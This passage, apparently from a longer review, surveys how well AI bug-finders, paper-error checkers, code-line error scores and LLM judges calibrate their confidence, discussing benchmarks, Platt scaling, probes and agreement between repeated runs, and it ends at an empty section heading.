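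Checking candidate findings this way costs much more than generating them. The panel cost $0.86 per finding, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort produced findings for about half a cent each. A confidence score that showed which findings to check first would therefore be useful.

### The human check of the panel

One of the paper's authors graded 180 of the sampled findings without seeing the panel's verdicts or which model had reported each finding. Paina and colleagues report that this author agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings on which both reached a decision.

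| Author's verdict | Panel confirmed | Panel rejected | Panel undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 103 | 0 | 0 | 103 |
| Not real | 9 | 19 | 6 | 34 |
| Unsure | 35 | 5 | 3 | 43 |

In all nine disagreements, the panel confirmed a finding that the author had rejected. The author was unsure about another 43 findings, and the panel confirmed 35 of them. The author therefore clearly supported 103 of the panel's 147 confirmations in this sample, or 70%.

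If the author's definite verdicts are right, between 57% and 81% of the 180 findings are real. The upper bound counts every unsure case as a real bug. The panel confirmed 86% of the findings it decided. It may still be right where the author was unsure, because a judge that ran the code could have settled a question the author could not. But the unsure cases are probably the hard ones, and the 93% figure doesn't measure the panel's reliability on them.

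### One score, several meanings of real

Suppose an agent assigned 90% confidence to every finding. The table compares that score with the share of findings that count as real under each definition.

| A finding is real if... | Share that are real | A score of 90% is... |
|---|---|---|
| maintainers fixed it within 18 months | 5–8% | 82 to 85 points too high |
| maintainers would fix it within ten years (projection) | 21–27% | 63 to 69 points too high |
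| the human grader accepted it | 57–81% | 9 to 33 points too high |
| the panel confirmed it | 85% | 5 points too high |

With maintainers' fixes as labels and a precision of 7%, the Brier score would be about 0.75. With the panel's verdicts as labels, the same findings and confidence scores would give 0.13. Recalibrating the tool on one set of labels would also make its confidence less accurate on the other. For example, a tool recalibrated from 90% to 7% would be 78 points too low when judged by the panel's verdicts.

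The definition of a real flaw also affects comparisons between models. If a flaw counts as real when the panel judges it so, a 90% confidence score would be 5 points too low for GPT-5.4 and 26 points too high for Claude Sonnet 5. If it counts as real when maintainers fix it, the same score would be far too high for both models, by nearly the same amount.

Agents and maintainers also tend to find different kinds of bug. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of agents' findings but 9.9% of maintainers' fixes. For code that handles some supported kinds of input but not another, the shares were 7.7% and 18.0%. Maintainers' bugs more often appeared only in a particular environment or required a person to look at the rendered output. Paina and colleagues suggest that people tend to fix failures they can observe, whereas agents more often find faulty logic with subtle effects. They estimate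 that more than two thirds of the agents' valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least ten years at the current pace. This estimate extrapolates from a curve fitted to 18 months of fixes, and their three candidate curves give ten-year totals from 7,200 to 9,400 bugs.

In an appendix, Paina and colleagues define a bug as a defect that a maintainer would fix if shown it along with an available fix. This definition would suit many users better than any in the table, but neither of their measures captures it. A bug may remain unfixed because no maintainer has noticed it, and maintainers may not bother to fix a bug that has been demonstrated. Researchers could measure bugs under this definition by sending maintainers a random sample of findings with proposed repairs and counting how many they accept.

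Even under a single definition, a confidence score that suits one repository can be far too high for another. Averaged over the model runs, 22.9% of findings on pypdf, a library for handling PDF files, matched a maintainer's fix, compared with 1.2% on pygments, which colours source code for display. The match rate also varies with the search method. In single sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65 findings across the 20 repositories, and 32% matched a fix. With the batches and the fuller instructions, it reported 2,774, and 7% matched.

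### Confidence levels without a tally

The agents in PROBE rated their confidence in each finding as high, medium or low. The prompt defines these levels by how much the agent has checked. High means the agent has identified a specific input or caller that triggers the bug and has checked for obvious safeguards, such as earlier validation. Medium means the logic looks wrong, but at least one step rests on an unverified assumption. Low means the code resembles a known kind of bug, but something elsewhere may prevent it. Under the prompt, agents must rate severity separately and report doubtful findings at low confidence rather than leave them out.

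The levels have no percentages, so a calibration check would first have to assign them. The prompt includes the warning "If most of your findings are marked High, you are almost certainly over-confident". Whether that is good advice depends on the definition of a real bug. The panel confirmed at least 89% of the findings from six of the nine models, so those models could have marked most findings high and been about right by the panel's standard. Even a medium rating would usually have been too confident if only bugs that maintainers fixed counted as real.

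Paina and colleagues do not break down validity by confidence level in the main results or the appendices, so it is unknown whether findings marked high were real more often than those marked low. The 900 sampled findings already have both a stated confidence level and a panel verdict, so a first answer would need no new audits. If the levels were used evenly, each would have about 300 findings, enough to estimate its validity to within about four points. For a single model, each level would have about 33 findings, and the margin would be around twelve points.

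### From acknowledged errors to any mistake

Audits of scientific papers have the same problem of definition. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their authors acknowledged, 59 through corrections and 32 through retractions. Each model received the text and figures of a paper and had to list every error with its location. A flag counted as true only if it matched an acknowledged error in location and description.

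OpenAI's o3 did best, with 6.1% precision and 21.1% recall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, at 10.1%, with 3.1% precision. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The 6.1% resembles the precision figures in PROBE, but here most of the unmatched flags were probably false. Experts reviewed flags from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four papers, two in mathematics and two in materials science. They found only one real error outside the answer key, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram. In one false flag, o3 reported a contradiction between acid concentrations of 0.2 M and 0.006 to 0.016 M, but the first was the concentration before mixing and the second was the concentration in the final mixture.

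Seven months later, the checker in *To Err Is Human* reached 83% precision on published AI papers. It runs GPT-5 twice, first to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or inconsistent numbers, and then to recheck each flag and remove those it classifies as false. The 83% applies to the flags that remained after the second pass. The paper doesn't report precision for the first pass alone, so the benefit of the second is unknown.

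Part of the rise from 6% to 83% comes from a broader definition of error. SPOT counted only errors that had led to a correction or retraction, whereas *To Err Is Human* counts any objective mistake, including a reference to the wrong table. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in a sample of 2,500 papers, and at least one in 99.2% of them. Most of those flags would count as false under SPOT's rule. But the experts' review of o3's flags suggests that many of them would be false even under the broader definition, so models probably did improve.

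The 83% precision figure comes from reviews by the study's own authors. They reviewed only papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, which were between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue. Precision on the remaining papers could differ. With 316 flags, the sampling margin of error is about four percentage points, and somewhat larger if false flags cluster in certain papers.

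The study reports no confidence for individual flags, but the checker labels some mistakes as potentially substantive. Reviewers judged 62 of the 76 confirmed mistakes with that label to be substantive (82%), compared with 24 of the 187 without it (13%). Because these figures cover only mistakes that reviewers had confirmed, they show how well the label indicates importance, not whether it helps tell real mistakes from false ones.

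Researchers can avoid disputes over which flaws are real by planting errors themselves. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and checked that each was detectable from other evidence in the paper. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Both models are far behind the current frontier. In *To Err Is Human*, GPT-5 found 60% of the planted mistakes, but that study also used different prompts and different mistakes.

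Planted errors reliably measure recall but not precision, because nobody has labelled the other flags a model raises on the same paper. Alharbi did find one kind of baseless comment, as half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received. A model might guess correctly that such a figure has a flaw, but it would have no evidence. Alharbi also studies "calibration", meaning how closely models' review scores match human ones. The models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, while human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

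### What SPOT's confidence measures

Son and colleagues report that models have very low confidence in SPOT, and that this confidence matches their performance poorly. An appendix explains that the figure comes from repeated runs. They ran each model eight times per paper and counted the number of runs, c, that found each acknowledged error. The confidence for that error is the estimated chance of finding it at least once in K attempts:

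$$\hat{p} = 1 - \binom{8-c}{K}\Big/\binom{8}{K}.$$

An error that appeared in two of the eight runs gets a confidence of 0.25 for one attempt and 0.79 for four attempts. The researchers average these values over the acknowledged errors and compare the average with pass@4, the share of those errors that a model finds at least once in four runs.

This comparison can't test calibration. If K is 4, the average confidence is pass@4 calculated another way, and the two should agree apart from sampling noise. If K is 1, the average confidence is the share of errors found in a typical run, which can't exceed pass@4, and any gap would only show that four attempts find more errors than one attempt does.

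The calculation leaves out false flags. Suppose a model listed every conceivable error in every run. It would find all the acknowledged errors each time, so its confidence and its pass@4 would both be 100%, and it would look perfectly calibrated even though nearly all its flags were false. The low confidences in SPOT mean that models seldom found the known errors, and they don't measure how likely a flag is to be real. To measure that, the researchers would have to group all the flags from the eight runs, count how often each one recurred, and ask experts which were real.

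### When runs agree

Both audits show that repeated runs tend to find the same errors. In SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the known errors in an average run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. If every error had been equally easy to find and the runs had been independent, four runs would have found 56%. In PROBE, Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs in an average run and 26.7% in at least one of five, compared with 58% under the same assumptions. The runs therefore overlapped more in PROBE than in SPOT, although Son and colleagues are right that models rarely found the same error in most runs.

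Those figures cover only known errors. Paina and colleagues also measured how often findings recur whether or not they match a fix, because confidence based on agreement between runs requires this. On average, another run of the same model repeated 57% of a GPT-5.6 Luna run's findings and 63% of a Muse Spark run's. Merging duplicates across ten Luna runs reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472 distinct ones. To do this, a model had to compare 180,287 pairs, which cost $1,007, while the ten runs cost about $150. This matching is unnecessary when a model gives repeated yes-or-no verdicts on a fixed list of alerts.

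Keeping only the findings that recurred in all ten Luna runs raised precision against maintainers' fixes from about 7% to 10.5%. Agreement between runs therefore helps somewhat to predict which bugs maintainers will fix, but read as a probability, it would greatly overstate the chance of a fix for these findings, which all have an agreement of 1.0. Paina and colleagues don't report how often the panel confirmed the recurring findings. The panel confirmed 89% of the findings it decided from a single Luna run, so filtering by agreement could have raised that figure by at most 11 points.

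Their statistical model of repeated runs helps explain why unanimous findings can still be wrong. In the model, each possible finding has its own probability of appearing in a run, and the runs are independent given those probabilities. Ten appearances in ten runs are then strong evidence that a finding's probability is high, but they are evidence that the bug is real only if real bugs tend to have higher probabilities than false ones. Under a rule that keeps only findings that appear in all ten runs, a false bug with a 95% chance of appearing in each run has a 60% chance of being kept, while a real bug with a 50% chance of appearing in each run has about a one in a thousand chance.

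A false finding can have a high probability because every run uses the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. In *To Err Is Human*, the checker objected to a paper that used Z for a vector of probabilities, apparently because other papers usually use Z for something else, even though the paper had defined its notation clearly. The same model could easily repeat that mistake on every run.

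Runs can also share a fault in their input. The checker raised one false flag because the software that converted a PDF to text had dropped a square root, which made a correct formula look wrong. In an early version of SPOT's case study, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both flagged errors that came from faulty text conversion. After the researchers improved the conversion, o3 reported no errors in that paper.

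Switching models removes only some of these shared causes. In PROBE, every model received the same project summary, written by Claude Opus 5, so a mistake in it about which inputs a project supports could mislead them all. Different models also tend to find the same real bugs. Other models found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that all nine Luna runs in this comparison had found, but only 5% of those that none of the nine had found. Two models may report the same bug because it is easy to spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

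Pooling findings from many runs has the opposite problem. The last five of the ten Luna runs added 1,783 distinct findings to the 5,689 from the first five, and the fitted model predicts that new ones will keep appearing without limit. A fixed repository has only a finite number of bugs, U, so if K distinct findings have accumulated, the share that are false is at least

$$1 - \frac{U}{K}.$$

If the 20 repositories held 5,000 real bugs, at least 33% of the 7,472 pooled findings would be false. Nobody knows how many real bugs they hold, and ten runs can't establish that new findings would keep appearing forever. But if they did, false findings would eventually make up nearly all of the pool, even if most findings in any single run were real.

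## Line-by-line error probabilities for generated code

Some tools score every line of code, whereas a critic reports only selected flaws. Gros and Devanbu (2025) estimate how likely each line and token of a generated program is to need changing in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*. The scores don't describe the flaws, but a reviewer can use them to decide which lines to read first.

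### Labels from the smallest repair

To make the labels, the researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a smaller open model, write code for 1,775 problems. Most were contest problems or short exercises, and 200 were functions from popular GitHub projects. The researchers ran each program against tests the model hadn't seen. GPT-4o's programs passed on 46% of the problems and Qwen's on 34%.

For each failure, the researchers asked two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, for a repair that changed as little as possible. Both models had access to details of the failing tests and, where one existed, a reference solution. Of the repairs that passed every test, the researchers kept the one with the fewest changed or inserted lines. If no repair passed, they compared the program with the reference solution instead, or dropped the program if there was no reference solution.

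A token counts as correct if the repair keeps it and inserts nothing directly before it. A line counts as correct if all its tokens do. In a program GPT-4o wrote to rotate the digits of a number, only a ">=" had to change, so the line containing it counts as flawed and the others as correct. If a program passed all its tests, every line counts as correct.

The label records where one repair changed the code, but the same bug can often be fixed in several places. Suppose a function returns a total that is one too high. A programmer could start the count at 0 instead of 1, or subtract 1 in the return line. If the repair is equally likely to change either line, the best error probability for each is 50%, even though the program certainly has a bug. A critic that flagged the return line with 90% confidence could describe the bug correctly, yet its flag would count as false half the time. If the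 flaw is a missing check, the label falls on the code just after the place where the check belongs, and that code may be correct.

On contest problems, the smallest repairs replaced an average of 46% of the tokens in GPT-4o's programs, which is closer to a rewrite than a correction. The researchers found no repair for 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failed contest programs and had to drop them, so 60% of the programs they kept were correct, compared with 46% of all those GPT-4o wrote. Probabilities calibrated on this set would understate how often GPT-4o's code needs changing.

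### Four ways to score a line

All four methods estimate the chance that a line is correct. The simplest scores each line by the probability the model assigned to its least likely token when generating the code.

The second method compares repeated samples. The model writes five more programs for the same problem, with some randomness, and a token that appears in three of the five gets a score of 0.6. A line's score is the average over its tokens. In one comparison, the arithmetic mean gave a skill score of 0.03 before recalibration and the minimum gave −0.28, but both reached 0.14 afterward.

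To measure stated confidence, the researchers asked the model that wrote the code to reason about possible problems and then list a probability for each line. About 4% of GPT-4o's replies had the wrong length or format, and for those replies they substituted the base rate.

The fourth method is a probe. The researchers ran the finished code through either the 0.5-billion- or 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and recorded the activations in a middle layer. The probe reduces each token's activations to 32 numbers, then takes the maximum of each across the tokens in a line. A logistic regression converts these 32 maximums into a probability that the line is correct. The researchers trained the probe to minimise the Brier score on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every program was tested once.

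The table gives the results for lines written by GPT-4o. The last two columns show the scores after Platt scaling, which recalibrates by fitting two parameters to labelled examples.

| Method | ECE | Skill | AUROC | ECE after Platt | Skill after Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.29 | −0.34 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Repeated samples | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
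| Probe, 0.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Probe, 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Before recalibration, only the probes beat the base rate. But they had been trained on thousands of labelled lines and the other methods had seen none, so the scores after Platt scaling are a fairer comparison. GPT-4o's stated confidence ranked lines almost as well as the small probe did, and its main fault was that its stated values were poorly calibrated. The probes' lead was larger on Qwen's code, where they reached skill scores of 0.31 and 0.33 after Platt scaling, while no other method exceeded 0.13.

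### How Platt scaling works

Researchers had already found that raw confidence in generated code was unreliable. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, studied scores for whole completions, functions and repairs. When the average token probability of a completed line was above 90%, only 52% of the completions passed their tests. To correct the scores, they used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. In one common version, a raw score p becomes

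$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx+b)}}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where the fit chooses w and b.

The hypothetical critic with 100 flags gave a score of 0.9 to flags that were real 65% of the time, and 0.6 to flags that were real 45% of the time. Fitting the curve to those flags gives w ≈ 0.46 and b ≈ −0.39. For a raw score of 0.9, x is 2.20, so wx + b is 0.62 and the corrected score is 0.65. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.45. The curve also corrects scores that weren't in the examples, so a new flag with a raw score of 0.8 would get 0.56. AUROC doesn't change as long as w is positive.

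Temperature scaling drops b and fits only w. It can move scores towards or away from 0.5 but not across it, so it can't turn 0.6 into 0.45. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises. It can fit more complicated patterns than Platt scaling, but with only a few hundred labelled examples it is more likely to fit noise.

Spiess and colleagues found that even Platt scaling could need more than 64 labelled examples to produce a positive skill score, and that results kept improving as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. A curve fitted on one task can also fail on another. When they fitted one on line completion and applied it to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

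### When a useless score looks calibrated

Recalibration can make an uninformative score look well calibrated. Suppose 30 of 100 lines are flawed and a tool scores them at random. Random scores don't separate flawed lines from correct ones, so the fit sets w close to zero. The corrected score then depends almost entirely on b, and every line gets about a 30% chance of being flawed. The ECE is almost zero, but the scores have no skill, as when all 100 of the hypothetical critic's flags are scored 0.57.

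Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT-4o's token probabilities from 0.29 to 0.01, the lowest in the table, but their skill score reached only 0.03. In the 2024 study, average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but many skill scores stayed near zero. Spiess and colleagues therefore left out the ECE of any recalibrated score whose skill was below 0.05.

Rescaling a confidence score that carries no information does not make it useful, but giving the model better evidence can. Spiess and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's line completions with a form of P(True), and the skill score was zero after Platt scaling. It rose to 0.15 when they added five similar past completions to the prompt, each marked correct or incorrect. Adding five random examples instead left it at zero.

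### What a skill score of 0.2 is worth

Suppose 30 of 100 lines are flawed, which is roughly the share of GPT-4o's tokens that the repairs changed. A calibrated tool gives 50 lines a 50% chance of being flawed and the other 50 a 10% chance, so the first group contains 25 flawed lines and the second contains five. The tool's Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for predicting the 30% base rate for every line, which gives it a skill score of 0.19. Its AUROC is 0.74. The skill score and AUROC are both close to the small probe's.

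A reviewer who reads only the first half could find 25 of the 30 flawed lines, but half of the lines they read would be fine, and five flawed lines would go unread. Scores like these can help a reviewer decide where to start, but they don't justify accepting the remaining lines unread. An 80% cutoff also wouldn't work here, because no line scores above 50%.

A score of 0.2 is respectable compared with other forecasts. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the news site 538 scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches. Unlike a weather forecaster, though, a code reviewer can check the code.

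### Why a small model can score a larger one's code

The model behind the smaller probe could solve almost none of these problems itself, but it can still help score GPT-4o's code because the probe doesn't have to work out the right answer. The small model reads the finished code as text, so the probe doesn't need GPT-4o's own activations. The small model's activations carry information about each line and the code before it, and in training the probe learns which patterns in them tended to go with edits.

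Some of the probe's skill may come from recognising the type of problem rather than the bad line. By the paper's counts, repairs changed about 2% of GPT-4o's tokens on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and 49% on the GitHub functions. A tool that gave every token its dataset's average would have a token-level skill score of about 0.06 without distinguishing between tokens in the same dataset, compared with 0.14 for the small probe after Platt scaling.

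Gros and Devanbu also trained the probe on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. They measured skill against the fourth dataset's own base rate, so the probe got no credit for recognising the dataset. The table shows skill on GPT-4o's lines, with Platt scaling fitted separately on each dataset. MBPP+ is a set of short exercises, and the contest problems come from LiveCodeBench.

| Dataset | Token probability | Repeated samples | Stated confidence | Small probe, new dataset |
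|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| MBPP+ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GitHub functions | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The probe's skill fell from 0.19 on mixed data to at most 0.08, so a team would probably need labelled repairs from code like its own before relying on a probe. Stated confidence did best on the three sets of artificial problems, although its 0.36 on HumanEval+ is based on only 24 flawed programs. On the GitHub functions, which most resemble everyday work, stated confidence was nearly useless and repeated sampling did best. Repeated sampling also needs little labelled data, but the model has to write every program five more times.

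Finding the faulty line is easier once a reviewer knows that the program is wrong. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) labeled faulty lines by comparing incorrect programs with automatically repaired versions. Probes on the activations of the model that wrote the code distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones with an AUROC of up to 0.90. Predicting faulty lines was much harder when the data mixed correct and incorrect programs. Among programs known to be wrong, the three highest-ranked lines included the fault 81% of the time in the best setting. By comparison, three random lines from a 15-line program would include a given faulty line 20% of the time. These results measure how well the probes rank programs and lines, so they don't show whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated.

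### One curve for many kinds of code

Platt scaling gives the same correction to every case with the same raw score, which can hide large errors in particular groups. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) recalibrated scores for whole programs, including programs from a benchmark that covers 40 programming languages. After Platt scaling, the mean squared calibration error for Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs was 0.250, equivalent to an error of about 50 percentage points. A method that also accounted for language, length and complexity cut it to 0.036, or about 19 percentage points. Over the whole benchmark, that method raised skill from 0.16 to 0.32.

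The gain was larger for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on contest problems, where skill rose from 0.19 to 0.76. However, most of that model's failures there were replies with no runnable code, and many of these may have been identifiable by length alone.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested 14 open models on revising existing code. The models had to repair bugs or security weaknesses found by fixed rules, or carry out a human reviewer's request. The study scores proposed revisions, not flags. A low score for a repair doesn't mean the bug is false, because a model can repair a real bug badly. The researchers counted a revision as correct if it matched the developer's own or, by a looser measure, if it brought the code closer to the developer's version.

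With the average token probability and one Platt curve per task, the corrected scores were often little better than a constant. On security repairs, by the looser measure, the scores for eight of the 14 models fell within one tenth of the scale, and those for the other six covered only two tenths. On bug repairs by the best-performing model, no revision scored above 0.44 for an exact match when confidence was averaged over the whole revision, so a cutoff of 0.8 would have rejected every revision.

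Average token probability works poorly here because most of a revision copies existing code. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that matters has 0.2, the average is 0.98, compared with 0.99 if no token were doubtful, while the lowest probability is 0.2. With the lowest probability as the score, bug-repair scores covered 50% to 90% of the scale's range, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08. On reviewers' requests, ECE was still 0.14 or more for most models.

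Lin and colleagues then fitted separate curves for groups of similar cases, a method they call local Platt scaling. An embedding model converts each task and proposed revision into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups cases whose numbers and raw scores are similar. Each group has its own w and b. For a case that belongs to no group, they use either the general curve or the raw score.

Local scaling reduced ECE by as much as 0.16 on reviewers' requests, from 0.24 to 0.08 for one DeepSeek model. The reduction on bug and security repairs was at most 0.05 with the lowest token probability as the raw score. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of human requests, which also changed more between the training and test sets than the rule-based tasks did.

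The reported gains come from the best grouping settings, which a team wouldn't know in advance. In tests with two models, labelling 20% to 40% of the new cases was enough to find settings that worked about as well. For reviewers' requests, that is 180 to 360 revisions.

### From code to ordinary prose

Gros and Devanbu also tested whether a probe trained only on code could detect errors in prose. They applied the small probe trained on GPT-4o's programs to 1,200 samples from HaluBench, a collection of correct and made-up answers from several fields. The probe scored each answer as a whole rather than line by line.

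Its AUROC was 0.72, slightly below the 0.76 it reached on lines of code. But its probabilities were too high, even after Platt scaling fitted on code. After the researchers fitted a new curve on labelled HaluBench answers, the skill score was 0.07. Part of the ranking could come from recognising the field, if made-up answers are more common in some fields than in others. Probes on later layers transferred less well than those on the middle layer.

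## Model judges: stated confidence, token probabilities and probes

Researchers have also compared stated confidence, token probabilities and probes for judges, the general-purpose language models that developers prompt to grade or compare outputs. A judge's confidence usually applies to a verdict, such as "response A is better", rather than to a particular flaw. But if only one of two responses contains an error, choosing between them amounts to identifying the flawed one without locating the error.

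### Three scores from the same judges

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each pair has one correct response and one that is subtly wrong. To measure stated confidence ("self-confidence"), they had the judge write its choice, a number from 0 to 100 and then an explanation. To measure agreement between runs ("multiple-prompting"), they ran the judge ten times and took the share of runs that gave the majority choice. To measure token probability ("logprob"), they rescaled the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to one and took the larger.

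Eight judges have results for all three. The second column gives accuracy in the stated-confidence test.

| Judge | Pairs right | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
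| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 27% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral NeMo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than token probability for six of the eight. The scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are swapped between two of the paper's tables, but the count is six either way. Newer models have superseded all 14 judges, so the comparison between scores is more useful today than the size of the errors.

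Even the better score, stated confidence, was seldom informative. The paper's Brier scores imply that only two of the 14 models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had a positive skill score for it. GPT-4o's skill score was about −0.6, so a developer would have got a much better Brier score by giving each of its verdicts a 50% chance of being correct.

The scores differ partly because of the two-way choice. With two options, the larger rescaled probability and the share of runs that agree with the majority are always at least 0.5, but a stated confidence can be lower. GPT-4.1 nano got 28% of pairs right in the token-probability test, so its ECE had to be at least 0.22, the gap between its accuracy and the minimum confidence of 0.5.

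An accuracy of 20% on a two-way choice is also strange, because guessing would get half the pairs right. The scoring may have counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the right response in both orders, in which case guessing would get 25%. That would make the judges look more overconfident than they were, because their confidence would refer to a single verdict while the accuracy would require two correct ones.

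### Better confidence or better verdicts

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues combine the judges. Another model, the "fuser", reads the question, both responses, and every judge's choice, confidence and explanation, then makes its own choice and states a new confidence. This method isn't recalibration, because it doesn't adjust any judge's probabilities against past results.

With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, 86% of verdicts were right and ECE was 0.06, compared with 77% and 0.12 when the same model judged alone. A simple majority vote got 80% right, with an ECE of 0.11. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12. GPT-4o as the fuser overruled it correctly on 6 pairs and wrongly on 112, which brought accuracy back to 50%, and its ECE rose to 0.44.

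Most of the improvement in calibration probably came from better verdicts. If a model always states about 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 77% to 86% shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy without making the confidence more informative. At 86% accuracy, stating 86% confidence for every verdict would produce a Brier score of 0.118, and the best fuser scored 0.12. Its skill score was therefore about zero, compared with roughly 0.08 for Qwen3-235B alone. The fuser's verdicts can be trusted more, but its stated confidence helps little in deciding which of them to check.

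### A probe on the judge's activations

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, left each judge unchanged and trained a probe to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. The judge reasons about two responses, with instructions to mention any doubts, and then gives its verdict. The probe multiplies each of a middle layer's activations at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. This sum, cut off at 0 and 1, is the confidence.

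Each probe was trained on 4,000 verdicts to minimise the Brier score. Half the verdicts were on questions with a known answer, and half were on human preferences, where a verdict counts as right if it matches the person's choice.

Besides ECE, they report the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To calculate it, they sort the n verdicts from lowest to highest confidence and keep a running total of the errors:

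$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j - c_j)\,c_j.$$

The Kuiper statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest values this total reaches, including its starting value of zero. The extra factor of c gives more weight to errors at high confidence, which matter most when a tool acts only on confident verdicts. For the hypothetical critic with 100 flags, the total is −0.036 after the 40 flags scored 0.6 and −0.171 after the 60 scored 0.9. If we ignore movements within each group, the statistic is 0.17, compared with an ECE of 0.21.

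The table gives ECE for three of the eight judges. The probes' training data came from the same collection as the known-answer questions, but not from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge | Test | Stated | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Known answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
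| Qwen 32B | Known answers | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Known answers | 0.152 | 0.103 | 0.119 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | JudgeBench | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | RewardBench | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.192 |

For Llama and Qwen, the probe cut the error by about half on JudgeBench and by much more on questions like those in its training set. For GPT-OSS, repeated runs had a lower ECE than the probe on both sets of questions, although the probe did best on the Kuiper statistic. A probe uses about 90% less compute than ten runs because the judge runs only once, but it saves none compared with stated confidence, which also needs one run.

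On RewardBench, the probes' confidence was too low. RewardBench is easier than JudgeBench, and judges averaged 86% accuracy on it, compared with 67% on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that stated confidence is nearly always high, so it looks well calibrated wherever judges are nearly always right. The probes had been trained on harder questions and gave lower scores.

The training objective affects which benchmark a probe is better calibrated on. When the researchers trained Llama 70B's probe with cross-entropy, another standard objective, instead of the Brier score, its ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.07 on RewardBench, the easier test, but rose from 0.06 to 0.22 on JudgeBench, the harder one.

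The probes improved on stated confidence much more in calibration than in ranking. On JudgeBench, their AUROC was only about 0.01 higher on average across seven judges, and for GPT-OSS the probe's AUROC was lower. Each probe was trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts, whereas stated confidence was not fitted to any labels. Platt scaling fitted to the same labels might have closed much of the calibration gap, as it did for GPT-4o's confidence in its code. A probe would probably need retraining whenever the judge changes.

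These results also suggest that judges are less overconfident than the earlier JudgeBench figures imply. The Llama 70B judge was right 64% of the time here, with a stated-confidence ECE of 0.145. Tian and colleagues reported 42% and 0.47 for a Llama model of the same size. Their accuracy may be lower because they counted a judge as right only if it was right in both orders. A judge that is right 64% of the time would meet that standard 41% of the time if its two verdicts were independent. The prompts also differed, since the judge here reasoned before stating its confidence.

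### Whether token probabilities are better

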